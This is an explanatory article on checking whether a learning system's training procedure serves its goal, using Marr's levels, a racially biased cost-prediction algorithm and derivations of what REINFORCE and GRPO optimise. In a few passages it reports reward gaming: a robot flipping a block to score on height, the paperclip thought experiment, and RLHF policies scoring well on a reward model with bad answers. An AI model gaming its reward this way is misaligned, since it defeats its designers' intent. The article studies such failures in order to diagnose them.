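# Does the training procedure serve the goal? How to test a learning system's algorithm against what it is meant to achieve

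## Goal, procedure and implementation in a learning system

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from data. Its engineers have a goal for it, such as answering questions correctly or winning a game. To reach that goal, they choose a training procedure, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the program's parameters (its internal numbers) in response to examples or scores. The procedure needs something measurable to improve, such as points in a game or the share of answers that match an answer key. A system can do well on the measure without achieving the goal, so an argument or a test is needed to show whether it achieves both.

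In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) asked whether, in such systems, "the logic of the algorithmic level" is "the right one to achieve the computational-level goal". They also asked whether the goal is the one that people care about, and whether the architecture (the layout of the neural network) suits the algorithm that it has to learn or carry out.

The terms come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that an information-processing system needs description at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and procedure, and the implementation level covers how hardware or software carries out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recounts one of Marr's examples, a cash register.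 At the computational level, the register does addition, because shoppers expect the same total regardless of the order in which their items are rung up. The choice between decimal and binary digits belongs to the algorithmic level, and the choice between gears and chips to the implementation level.

Marr listed "the logic of the strategy" under the computational level, in a table that Boza reproduces in *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. Hamrick and Mohamed's question therefore spans two levels, because answering it requires a reason why carrying out the procedure would achieve the goal. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, give an example of such a reason from the brain. A network of neurons that controls where the eyes point receives signals for eye velocity and must produce signals for eye position. It computes an integral, which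 suits the task because position is the integral of velocity. A circuit that factorised numbers would not point the eyes correctly, however accurate it was. Studying the neurons alone would not show why integration suits the task, because the reason is a fact about eyes.

### A game-playing program at three levels

Hamrick and Mohamed's first example is DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DQN uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward, a number that comes back after each action. The goal is to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible. The Bellman equation expresses that goal mathematically. It sets the value Q of taking action a in situation s equal to the immediate reward r plus the value of the best action available afterwards:

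Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next situation, a′ ranges over the actions possible in it, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.

At the algorithmic level, DQN uses Q-learning. After a move, the program computes the bracket on the right from its current estimates and shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards the result. SARSA, an alternative, uses the action the program actually takes next instead of the best one. Hamrick and Mohamed treat these as different ways of reaching the same goal. At the implementation level, they list the neural network that stores the estimates, the optimiser that adjusts it, a replay buffer (a store of past moves for reuse) and a target network (an older copy of the network, used to compute the right-hand side).

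This division is useful when somebody criticises the program. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that DQN does not really know what a paddle or a ball is in the game Breakout. Hamrick and Mohamed find two complaints in this. The first is about the goal. DQN's goal is only to maximise score, so anyone who wants the program to understand objects should write their discovery into the objective. The second is about the implementation. A convolutional network turns the screen into a pattern spread over many numbers, which may be a poor way to represent discrete things. A better network would address only the second complaint.

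Their analysis also applies to parts of a system. A convolutional network passes the same small filters over every region of an image, and Hamrick and Mohamed take its goal to be a translation-invariant representation, one that stays the same when an object moves across the image. This suits recognition, because a cat should be recognised wherever it appears, but not localisation. If two pictures differ only in where the cat is, a fully invariant network gives the same output for both, so it must report the wrong position for at least one of them, and further training cannot change that. Practical networks can locate objects only to the extent that some of their layers preserve information about position. In this case, simple reasoning reveals the mismatch between goal and procedure before any training.

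### The procedure that trains and the procedure that the model learns

Marr's scheme has one place for a procedure, but a learning system has two procedures. DQN's engineers wrote the training procedure, Q-learning. Training then produced the learned procedure, which nobody wrote and which the network uses to turn a screen into action values. The algorithms and representations of large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, also emerge from training, and no programmer defines them in advance, as Ku and colleagues point out. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, write that people understand the hardware and software and set the objective themselves, yet fail to predict many of the models' behaviours from the objective, the training data and the architecture.

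Either the training procedure or the learned procedure can fail the goal, and Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, collect cases of both. The training procedure is at fault in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, in which a machine rewarded for making paperclips converts the earth into paperclip factories, as the reward favours. The learned procedure is at fault in an old and possibly apocryphal story in which researchers in the 1960s trained a network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. They had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network learned to tell the weather. In a better documented case, models that represent the meaning of sentences often treated one sentence as the negation of another merely because it contained an extra word. This rule had worked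 in the training data, where most negations added a "not". In the last two cases, training reduced error on the examples, as it should, but a rule unrelated to the goal was enough to do so.

The training objective can also affect the learned procedure in ways unrelated to the task. Language models first learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. McCoy and colleagues reasoned in 2024 that such models should therefore do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness is irrelevant. Ku and colleagues report the results for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. On a simple cipher, it decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and 13% of those that were unlikely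 strings of words. GPT-4 is an old model, but the method of deriving a specific failure from the objective and then testing for it still applies.

Ku and colleagues place the training objective at the computational level and the learned procedure at the algorithmic level, whereas Hamrick and Mohamed, in their account of DQN, place the training algorithm at the algorithmic level. Tomaso Poggio, who worked out the levels with Marr in the 1970s, revises them more thoroughly in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012). He adds learning as a level above computation, and evolution above that. He argues that a description of a learning algorithm and its built-in assumptions may be deeper and more useful than a description of what it happens to learn, because someone who knows how object recognition can be learned can build a machine that recognises objects without understanding how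 the machine does it.

Two colleagues' remarks at the end of Poggio's paper cast doubt on the extra level. Joel Leibo could not see how anyone would describe a complex system completely at the level of "learning". Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has a theory, an algorithm and a mechanism of its own, and so deserves a second column next to the first. Nishihara's arrangement is the more useful one for testing whether a procedure serves a goal, because it keeps apart two things that can fail separately. For DQN it looks like this:

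| Level | Training | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find parameters that lead to high scores | Choose a high-scoring action for each screen |
| Algorithmic | Q-learning | Unknown until somebody investigates |
| Implementation | Optimiser, replay buffer, target network | The network's units and weights |

### Can anyone study the levels apart?

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely", and his critics dispute that the coupling is loose. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, grants that the separation works for ordinary computing. A programmer can state the problem of sorting a list, then choose between quicksort and bubble sort, then choose a machine. Pillow argues that brains can't be divided this cleanly, and that in deep learning the architecture and the learning rule are often fundamental to what a network can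 compute. Pillow adds that one could place recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, at any of the three levels. Hamrick and Mohamed also place the same thing at different levels, treating the convolutional network as implementation when they discuss DQN and as algorithm when they discuss vision. They regard this as flexibility, and they welcome disagreement over where things belong because it makes assumptions explicit.

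Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, doubts that anyone can build or test a theory within a single level. A theory of the goal alone has too few constraints. If a theorist claims that some behaviour is optimal and the claim fails, the theorist can revise the assumed task or environment until the behaviour looks optimal again. An engineer who restates the goal after seeing what a model does is doing the same thing. Behaviour alone does not identify the algorithm either. Psychologists argued for decades over whether people sort things into categories by remembering individual examples or by forming an average, because models of both kinds fitted people's choices in a classic experiment. Choosing between the two algorithms took evidence from the implementation level. In 2013, Mack and colleagues found that brain activity during the task agreed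 better with memory for examples.

Researchers can also mix the levels without noticing. Surprisal theory holds that less predictable words are harder to process, and its users often present it as a computational-level theory. But *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) points out that researchers who choose a language model because its predictions fit human data have already chosen a particular algorithm.

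Defenders of the levels can accept most of this. Bechtel and Shagrir hold that each level answers a different question and that the answers constrain one another. Knowing the environment narrows the search for algorithms, and knowing the components rules some algorithms out. Schulz and Dayan also expect the levels to become intertwined, but they keep them apart in order to locate faults. An agent may be solving the wrong problem, like the paperclip maximiser. It may have adapted to the wrong environment, like the tank detector. Or it may have the right problem but compute a bad solution, like an agent that learns only from past rewards and keeps repeating an action after it has stopped being rewarded. The first fault calls for a new reward, the second for new data and the third for a new algorithm. Even Love, who suggests that the levels may have outlived their usefulness, concedes that they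 may still help researchers to see which data bear on a theory.

The three questions are still worth asking, but the objection means they can't be answered independently. The same update rule may serve a goal with one network and set of data and fail to serve it with another, so a test of the rule has to specify the data, the reward and the network as well.

### The vocabulary of training by reward

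Engineers now apply reinforcement learning to language models as well as to game-playing programs. A toy case can illustrate the main terms. A language model is asked only one question, "What is the capital of Australia?", and can give only two answers.

The system's **policy** is the probability distribution over outputs that it assigns to each input. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of Australia, it answers "Canberra" with probability 0.2 and "Sydney" with probability 0.8. The **reward** is a number for each output, here 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", so the policy's average reward is 0.2. The **checker** is the program or model that determines whether an output earns the reward.

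A **gradient update** is a small change to the parameters in the direction that raises some quantity fastest. Suppose the toy model has one parameter θ, and the probability of "Canberra" is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The average reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p), or 0.16 when p is 0.2. Adding 0.16 to θ raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.20 to about 0.23. Large models have billions of parameters, and their training procedures estimate the slope from sampled answers, so a single update is noisy and only the average update has a definite direction.

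The **reference model** is the model as it stood before the training stage in question, in this case the one that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2. Many procedures subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model, so that the pursuit of reward does not wreck abilities the model already had. The usual yardstick is the **KL divergence**, which measures how far one distribution P lies from another distribution Q (a different Q from the one in the Bellman equation):

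KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over outputs of P(output) · log [ P(output) / Q(output) ]

If training brings the toy policy to 0.5 for each answer, its divergence from the reference model is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.8), about 0.22 with natural logarithms. The divergence of the reference model from the policy is about 0.19. The difference between the two directions can be much larger. A policy that always answers "Canberra" has a divergence of log 5, about 1.61, from the reference model. The divergence in the opposite direction is infinite, because the reference model often gives an answer the policy never gives.

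**Comparison data** can replace a numerical reward when nobody can write one down. A rater sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one, for instance "Canberra" over "Sydney". The mark doesn't show how strongly the rater preferred it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements. Keller and Eisenmann describe human raters labelling a model's outputs by how well they match the desired behaviour, and further training that makes the model give the preferred kind of response more consistently. In the standard version, engineers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the policy to score well on it. The reward is then itself the output of a learned model, and the policy can earn a high score with answers that the raters would have marked down.

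## Stating the goal precisely enough to test a procedure against it

A policy that earns its reward with bad answers has failed only relative to some goal, and most goals are at first too vague to judge a policy against. "Answer questions correctly" doesn't specify which questions matter, how many attempts the model gets or how long it may take. Two engineers could agree on that goal, test the same model and disagree about whether its training had worked.

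A testable goal settles five things:

- the inputs, and how often each kind of input turns up
- the outputs that the system may give
- the quantity to make as large as possible
- the constraints, which no gain in that quantity can buy off
- the computing budget, both for training and for each answer

People need to state the goal without copying the training objective. Ku and colleagues treat that objective as the goal in order to predict how language models behave, but doing so can't show whether the objective was a good choice. If a chatbot's goal is defined as predicting the next token, then training on next-token prediction trivially serves the goal, and the definition leaves out the user's goal of getting a correct answer.

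### When an approximate answer is the right one

The right procedure can depend on the computing budget. Hamrick and Mohamed use the travelling-salesman problem: given the distance between every pair of cities, find the shortest path that visits each city exactly once. Ten cities allow about 1.8 million routes, and a computer that checks a billion routes a second can check them all in about 2 milliseconds. For 20 cities, it would need almost 39 years. A faster exact method, which builds long routes out of the best short ones, takes roughly n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities. That computer could use it to solve the problem for 20 cities in under a second, but would need more than 100,000 years for 60. Specialised solvers do far better on many real maps, but in the worst case every known exact method takes exponential time.

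Hamrick and Mohamed suggest making efficiency part of the goal, so that a near-optimal route counts as a solution. Suppose a salesman starts at kilometre 0 of a straight road, has customers at kilometres 1, 4 and −1.5, and follows the rule "always go to the nearest customer not yet visited". He goes to 1, back to −1.5, then out to 4, a total of 9 km. Going to −1.5 first, then to 1 and 4, would take 7 km. If the goal is only to find the shortest route, the rule fails. If the goal is to find a route at most 30% longer than the shortest, within a second even for a thousand customers, the rule passes on this road, while checking every route fails because it takes too long with that many customers. The rule can do much worse on other maps, so the goal also has to specify which maps it covers.

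Psychologists make a similar allowance for people. In resource-rational analysis, which Ku and colleagues describe, researchers compare behaviour with the ideal solution and treat the deviations as clues to the mechanism behind it. Love's warning about revising goals after the fact also applies to budgets, so engineers should set the budget before they see the results.

### "Answer correctly" is several goals

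Suppose two models answer the same two questions. Model A answers the first correctly 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Model B answers them correctly 50% and 45% of the time. If the questions come up equally often, A's average success rate is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.50 and B's is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475, so A is slightly better.

Now let each model try every question four times, independently, and count a question as solved if at least one try is right. The chance of this is 1 minus the chance that all four tries fail. For A it is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 0.9999, on the first question and 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34, on the second, which averages 0.67. For B the two figures are 0.94 and 0.91, which average 0.92. B is now far ahead. Other readings of "answer correctly" give other results:

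| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one try | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| At least one of four tries right | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| All four tries right | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Success on the worse question | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Which row matters depends on how the model is used. If a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, one right answer in four is enough because the program can pick it out. A user who sees a single answer and can't check it cares about the first row. Someone who has the model repeat the same job unsupervised may care about the third.

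Which model wins also depends on the inputs and the budget. If the second question makes up more than about 53% of what people ask, B wins even on a single try. B already leads with two tries, by 0.72 to 0.59, but its large lead requires four, which cost about four times as much as one, so only someone who can pay for four tries gets it. Some training rules favour a model like A and others a model like B, so nobody can call such a rule right or wrong before picking a row.

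### Telling a wrong goal from a wrong procedure

When a system disappoints its engineers, they can imagine a perfect optimiser, a system that achieves the stated goal as fully as possible. If the perfect optimiser would also disappoint them, the goal is at fault, and a better algorithm will not help. If it would satisfy them, they should look for the fault in the procedure or its implementation.

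DeepMind (2020) describes researchers who wanted a robot to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The robot turned the red block upside down instead. Even a perfect optimiser could collect that reward without stacking anything, so the reward was wrong.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues, 2017) turned the same idea into a practical test. It uses small game environments in which the agent receives a reward, while a performance function hidden from the agent measures what the designers really want. The paper classes a difficulty as a specification problem if the two scores differ, and as a robustness problem if they agree but the agent still does badly. Outside a toy world, there is no ready-made performance function, so someone has to work out what it would measure.

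A weak procedure can also hide a bad goal. A robot too clumsy to flip the block would have earned little reward, and its engineers might have blamed the learning algorithm. They would have discovered the fault in the goal only after improving the algorithm.

A harder case is the hospital tool that Hamrick and Mohamed consider, which reads patients' electronic records. They give its goal as improving patient outcomes by predicting deterioration during the hospital stay. The tool could predict every deterioration without error and still not improve outcomes, but engineers may be tempted to test only its accuracy because they can measure that from old records. Hamrick and Mohamed ask what would count as a prediction that leaves enough time to act. A correct alarm one minute before a cardiac arrest would be nearly useless. Correct alarms can also add to "alerting fatigue", the tendency of staff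 to stop responding, if they are about patients whom the nurses are already watching.

*Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* (2024) reports that early-warning tools have often failed to improve patients' outcomes. The exception it cites, the Advanced Alert Monitor, combined its predictions with dedicated surveillance teams and a set protocol for follow-up. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024) suggests that such tools are useful where the diagnosis or prognosis is uncertain and where late or wrong care would do harm, conditions that accuracy does not measure.

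An accurate prediction can even lead to worse outcomes. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients and reserves it for those with the longest expected survival. To use invented numbers, suppose radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only from 65% to 70% for patients with slow-growing ones. The centre used to treat everyone, so a perfect model trained on its records predicts 40% and 70%. The centre then stops treating the patients with fast-growing tumours, who benefited most, and their survival falls to 20%. The two groups' survival rates are now further apart, so the model appears to have improved on a common measure of accuracy. The stated goal was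 to predict survival, but the centre needed to know how much treatment would improve it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that a model is useless for doctors' decisions if its predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after doctors start using it. If a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of heart attack and doctors respond with a drug that works, fewer than 30% will have one. If the rate stays at 30%, using the model has not reduced heart attacks in that group.

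A better goal for the hospital tool might define the inputs as the records of all adult ward patients, in the proportions in which they arrive. The outputs would be alerts, up to the number staff can handle. The quantity would be deaths and emergency transfers avoided, compared with similar wards without the tool. The constraint would be that no group of patients fares worse, and the budget would be one minute of computing per update. This goal makes it easy to recognise a fault in the procedure. For example, Hamrick and Mohamed mention the choice to group data into six-hour blocks. A tool built that way could miss a patient who declines within two hours, and the remedy would be to shorten the blocks and keep the goal unchanged.

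### The algorithm that predicted cost

A well-documented case of a wrong goal comes from American health insurance. Health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. In a simulation that removed this gap, the Black share of the patients put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

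The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs in the following year well, without using race as an input. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. A perfect predictor of cost would therefore still rank Black patients below equally sick White patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier abstract on the same algorithm, identifies the objective function as the root cause of the bias, not the prediction procedure or the data.

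Obermeyer and colleagues then checked this diagnosis by experiment. They trained three new predictors in the same way and changed only the label, the outcome that each learned to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each predictor ranked highest:

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
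| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each predictor did best on its own label, and none did badly on the other labels. An engineer comparing overall accuracy could have defended any of them, yet the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first predictor to the last. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) call this kind of bias harder to detect than others. One reason is that engineers usually measure accuracy against the same flawed label the algorithm was trained to predict.

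The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together with Obermeyer and colleagues, it replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, and kept the data sample, the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, which is 84% lower.

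In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to show that it did not discriminate or stop using it. The company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. This was true but did not address the complaint that cost was the wrong thing to predict. A 2024 federal rule bars discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", though the American College of Radiology has called the government's enforcement plans unclear. In June 2026, after a court had struck down the rule's gender identity provisions, the US health department, HHS, said it would keep enforcing the protections based on race.

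Even illness is only a stand-in for benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the programmes should go to the patients who will benefit most, and that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. If the programme can't help some of the sickest patients, even a perfect predictor of need would fall short of the goal, as the perfect predictor of survival did in the radiotherapy example. Estimating benefit takes evidence about what happens to similar patients with and without the programme, which is much harder to get than a count of illnesses.

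### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In 2018 safety researchers at DeepMind proposed a similar division into three specifications. The ideal specification is a perfect description of what the designers want. The design specification is the objective they give the system, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective that an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* has since applied these terms to the drafting of legal rules.

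The ideal specification for the care-management algorithm was to help the patients who would benefit most. The design specification was to predict cost, and the system's behaviour revealed that it did this well. Almost all of the failure was therefore a gap between the ideal and design specifications, which is the kind of wrong goal the perfect-optimiser test is used to detect. A poor procedure instead produces a gap between the design and revealed specifications.

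That second gap can arise because the update rule increases something other than the stated quantity, training stops too early, the code contains a bug, or the inputs change once the system is in use. Engineers often can't tell from the system's behaviour alone which cause is responsible, but they can check the update rule mathematically before training.

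## Deriving what a training procedure optimises

Checking an update rule takes three steps. The first is to write down the average update over all the answers the model might sample. The second is to find a function whose gradient equals that average. This function is the rule's **effective objective**. The third is to compare the effective objective, and the policy that maximises it, with the goal.

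We can do this by hand for the model that answers "Canberra" with probability p, set by one parameter θ. REINFORCE, the basic rule for learning from reward, samples an answer and changes θ by the reward times the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to θ. For "Canberra", the reward is 1 and the slope is 1 − p. For "Sydney", the reward is 0, so θ doesn't change. Since the model answers "Canberra" with probability p, the average update is p(1 − p). This is also the slope of p with respect to θ, so on average REINFORCE moves θ in the direction that increases p, the chance of a correct answer.

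The calculation also applies to large models because the gradient of an answer's log-probability is the gradient of its probability divided by the probability. Sampling weights each term by that same probability, which cancels the division.

### Three rules for right-or-wrong rewards

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, apply the method to rules that train language models on questions with checkable answers. Under each rule, the training procedure picks a question, samples M answers, marks them with the checker, gives each answer a weight, and changes the parameters so that answers with positive weights become more likely. Davis and Recht prove that if the weights depend only on whether the answer is right and how many of the others are right, the average update on a question is w(t) times the gradient of t, where t is the chance that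 the model answers that question correctly. The effective objective is then the average over questions of h(t), where h is the function whose slope is w.

REINFORCE gives each right answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0. Its w is 1 for every question, so h(t) = t.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages the update over the right ones. Each right answer is y with probability π(y)/t, so when at least one answer is right, the average update is ∇t/t, which is the gradient of log t. The rule skips the question when all M answers are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − t)^M, so w(t) = (1 − (1 − t)^M)/t. This approaches 1/t as M grows, so the effective objective is nearly log t when M is large. Davis and Recht note that it becomes exactly log t if the program keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of right answers.

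GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction only multiplies the average update by a constant, 1 − 1/M. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the step that changes the objective. Right-or-wrong rewards have a standard deviation of √(t(1 − t)), so in a large group w(t) = 1/√(t(1 − t)), which is the slope of 2·arcsin(√t).

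The weights show how hard each rule pushes on a question, given how often the model already gets it right:

| Chance of a correct answer | REINFORCE | GRPO, large groups | Rejection sampling, many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.33 | 1.11 |

A higher learning rate multiplies a whole column by the same factor, so only the ratios within a column matter. REINFORCE gives a question that the model gets right 10% of the time the same weight as one it gets right half the time. GRPO gives the harder question 1.67 times as much weight as the easier one, and rejection sampling gives it five times as much. GRPO also puts extra weight on questions that the model almost always gets right. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out this increase, which does not occur with the logarithm.

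The approximation is rough when groups are small. With eight answers per question, the weight on a question answered correctly 10% of the time is about 5.7 for rejection sampling, not 10, and about 2.3 for GRPO, not 3.33. With groups of two, GRPO gives every question a weight of 1, so it climbs t exactly as REINFORCE does. Implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant brings the objective closer to t. The derivation assumes that the answers come from the current policy. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) distinguishes the arcsine function from GRPO's published objective, which allows several updates on answers from an older policy.

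Deriving the average update can also show that a change to the training procedure has no effect. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the rewards on each question by a factor chosen for that question. If the rewards are right-or-wrong and GRPO then standardises them, the factor cancels, because it multiplies both the centred rewards and the standard deviation they are divided by. Tuning the factor then changes nothing, but removing the division restores the factor's effect.

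With graded rewards, the division can change the direction of the update as well as its size. *GradAlign* (2026) proves this with a policy that has three equally likely answers, scored in groups of two. If the answers earn 0, 1 and 10, the average reward is 3.67, so the gradient of expected reward lowers the middle answer's parameter almost as strongly as the worst one's. Standardising within a pair leaves only +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse. The middle answer is the better one as often as it is the worse one, so on average GRPO does not change its parameter.

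### Which model each objective prefers

Model A, from the discussion of goals, answers two equally common questions correctly 90% and 10% of the time, and model B answers them 50% and 45% of the time. The three effective objectives rank them as follows:

| Function averaged over the two questions | Model A | Model B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.500 | 0.475 | A |
| 2·arcsin(√t) | 1.571 | 1.521 | A |
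| log t | −1.204 | −0.746 | B |

The first row measures success on a single try, while the logarithm suits someone who can try repeatedly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows why. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is right. The gradient of log t equals the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on. Rejection sampling with M answers per question stops this sum at pass@M. With M = 1 it is the same as REINFORCE and A scores higher, but with M = 2 B already scores higher. In this case, M affects which model counts as better as well as how much compute training uses.

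GRPO's function has no similar interpretation in terms of tries. Davis and Recht say they are not sure why the arcsine should be a good scale for correctness.

### Where GRPO settles when it has a penalty

The penalty for moving away from the reference model has its own effect on where training ends up. In standard RLHF, the policy maximises its average reward minus β times KL(π ‖ π_ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum is

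π(o) = π_ref(o) · e^(r(o)/β) / Z

for each answer o, where r(o) is its reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, looked for GRPO's stationary policies, those that the procedure leaves unchanged once it reaches them. They left out clipping, a limit on the size of each change, which has no effect when steps are small. Every answer that a stationary policy still gives must satisfy

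π(o) = π_ref(o) / (1 − (A(o) − Ā)/β)

Here A(o) is the average standardised score of answer o when the rest of its group is sampled from the same policy π, and Ā is the average of A over the policy's answers. Since A depends on π, we have to solve this equation for π and cannot compute π directly from it.

The exponential disappears because of how GRPO computes its penalty. For each sampled answer, it computes the ratio u = π_ref(o)/π(o) and sets the penalty to u − log u − 1. Averaged over answers from the current policy, this penalty equals KL(π ‖ π_ref). But the update uses the penalty's slope, which GRPO computes with the sampled answers held fixed, ignoring that a different policy would have produced different answers. The resulting slope with respect to π(o) is 1 − π_ref(o)/π(o). The slope of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the other order, is −π_ref(o)/π(o). The extra 1 makes no difference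 because the probabilities must sum to 1, so GRPO's update follows the slope of KL(π_ref ‖ π) even though the penalty's average value is KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In the Canberra example, where the reference model gives the right answer 20% of the time, the two slopes are close when the policy is at 50%, at 1.39 for the intended divergence and 1.20 for the other. At 99%, they are about 6 and 80. Vojnovic and Yun solve the two-answer case exactly, and their formulas give these final chances of "Canberra":

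| Penalty strength β | RLHF optimum | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 0.04 | almost exactly 1 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

The lowest β was the default in a widely used training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper. At that setting, the difference hardly matters to an engineer who only wants correct answers. It matters more when β is meant to set a compromise, for instance between raters' preferences and the reference model's behaviour. Doubling every reward would move the RLHF optimum at β = 1 from 0.40 to 0.65, but the entries in the GRPO column would not change, because standardising the rewards removes their scale.

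The gap is widest for answers that are very unlikely under the reference model. If the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of one in a million and β is 0.1, the RLHF optimum gives it about 2%. GRPO's stationary policy gives it at least 90% with groups of two and at least 99% with very large groups. Training might never reach those probabilities, since it has to sample the answer before it can reinforce it, but GRPO's penalty would not keep the probability low as the RLHF penalty would.

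Vojnovic and Yun also describe two changes that fix these problems. Multiplying each penalty term by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's restores the intended divergence, and removing the division by the standard deviation restores the dependence on reward size. With both changes, the procedure has essentially the same optimum as RLHF.

### Updates that are the gradient of nothing

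The second step of the method can fail because some update rules have no effective objective. The best-known case is the policy gradient update in tasks with many steps and a discount factor γ. Besides discounting rewards, the correct gradient of the discounted total multiplies the update at the second step by γ, at the third by γ², and so on. Most implementations omit these factors. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update is not, in general, the gradient of any objective.

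Their proof uses a test that works for any rule. If two components of an update are the slopes of one function, then the rate at which the first component changes with the second parameter must equal the rate at which the second changes with the first parameter. Nota and Thomas apply this to a game with two decisions. The agent continues at the first with probability σ₁ and then picks the rewarded action at the second with probability σ₂, each controlled by its own parameter. Writing σ′ for a slope, the update has these components:

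- for the first parameter, γ · σ₁′ · σ₂
- for the second parameter, σ₁ · σ₂′

The cross-rates are γ · σ₁′ · σ₂′ and σ₁′ · σ₂′, which agree only if γ is 1. Otherwise, the slopes given by this update would add up to a net climb around some closed loops. A walker who goes round a closed loop on a hill returns to the starting height, so no hill can have these slopes.

In a second example, one parameter controls every decision, so the agent makes the same choice throughout. Always choosing the first action earns 1, then −2, then 100. Always choosing the second earns −1, then 2, then −100. With γ = 0, each decision counts only its immediate reward. The second decision pushes towards the second action twice as hard as the first decision pushes towards the first, so training approaches a total reward of −99, the worst possible. The result is also the worst possible under the discounted objective,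 which counts only the first reward when γ is 0.

Nota and Thomas then examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight left out the outer factor, and only one of the eight corresponding papers mentioned the omission. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the resulting update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted total, which is closer to what most engineers want.

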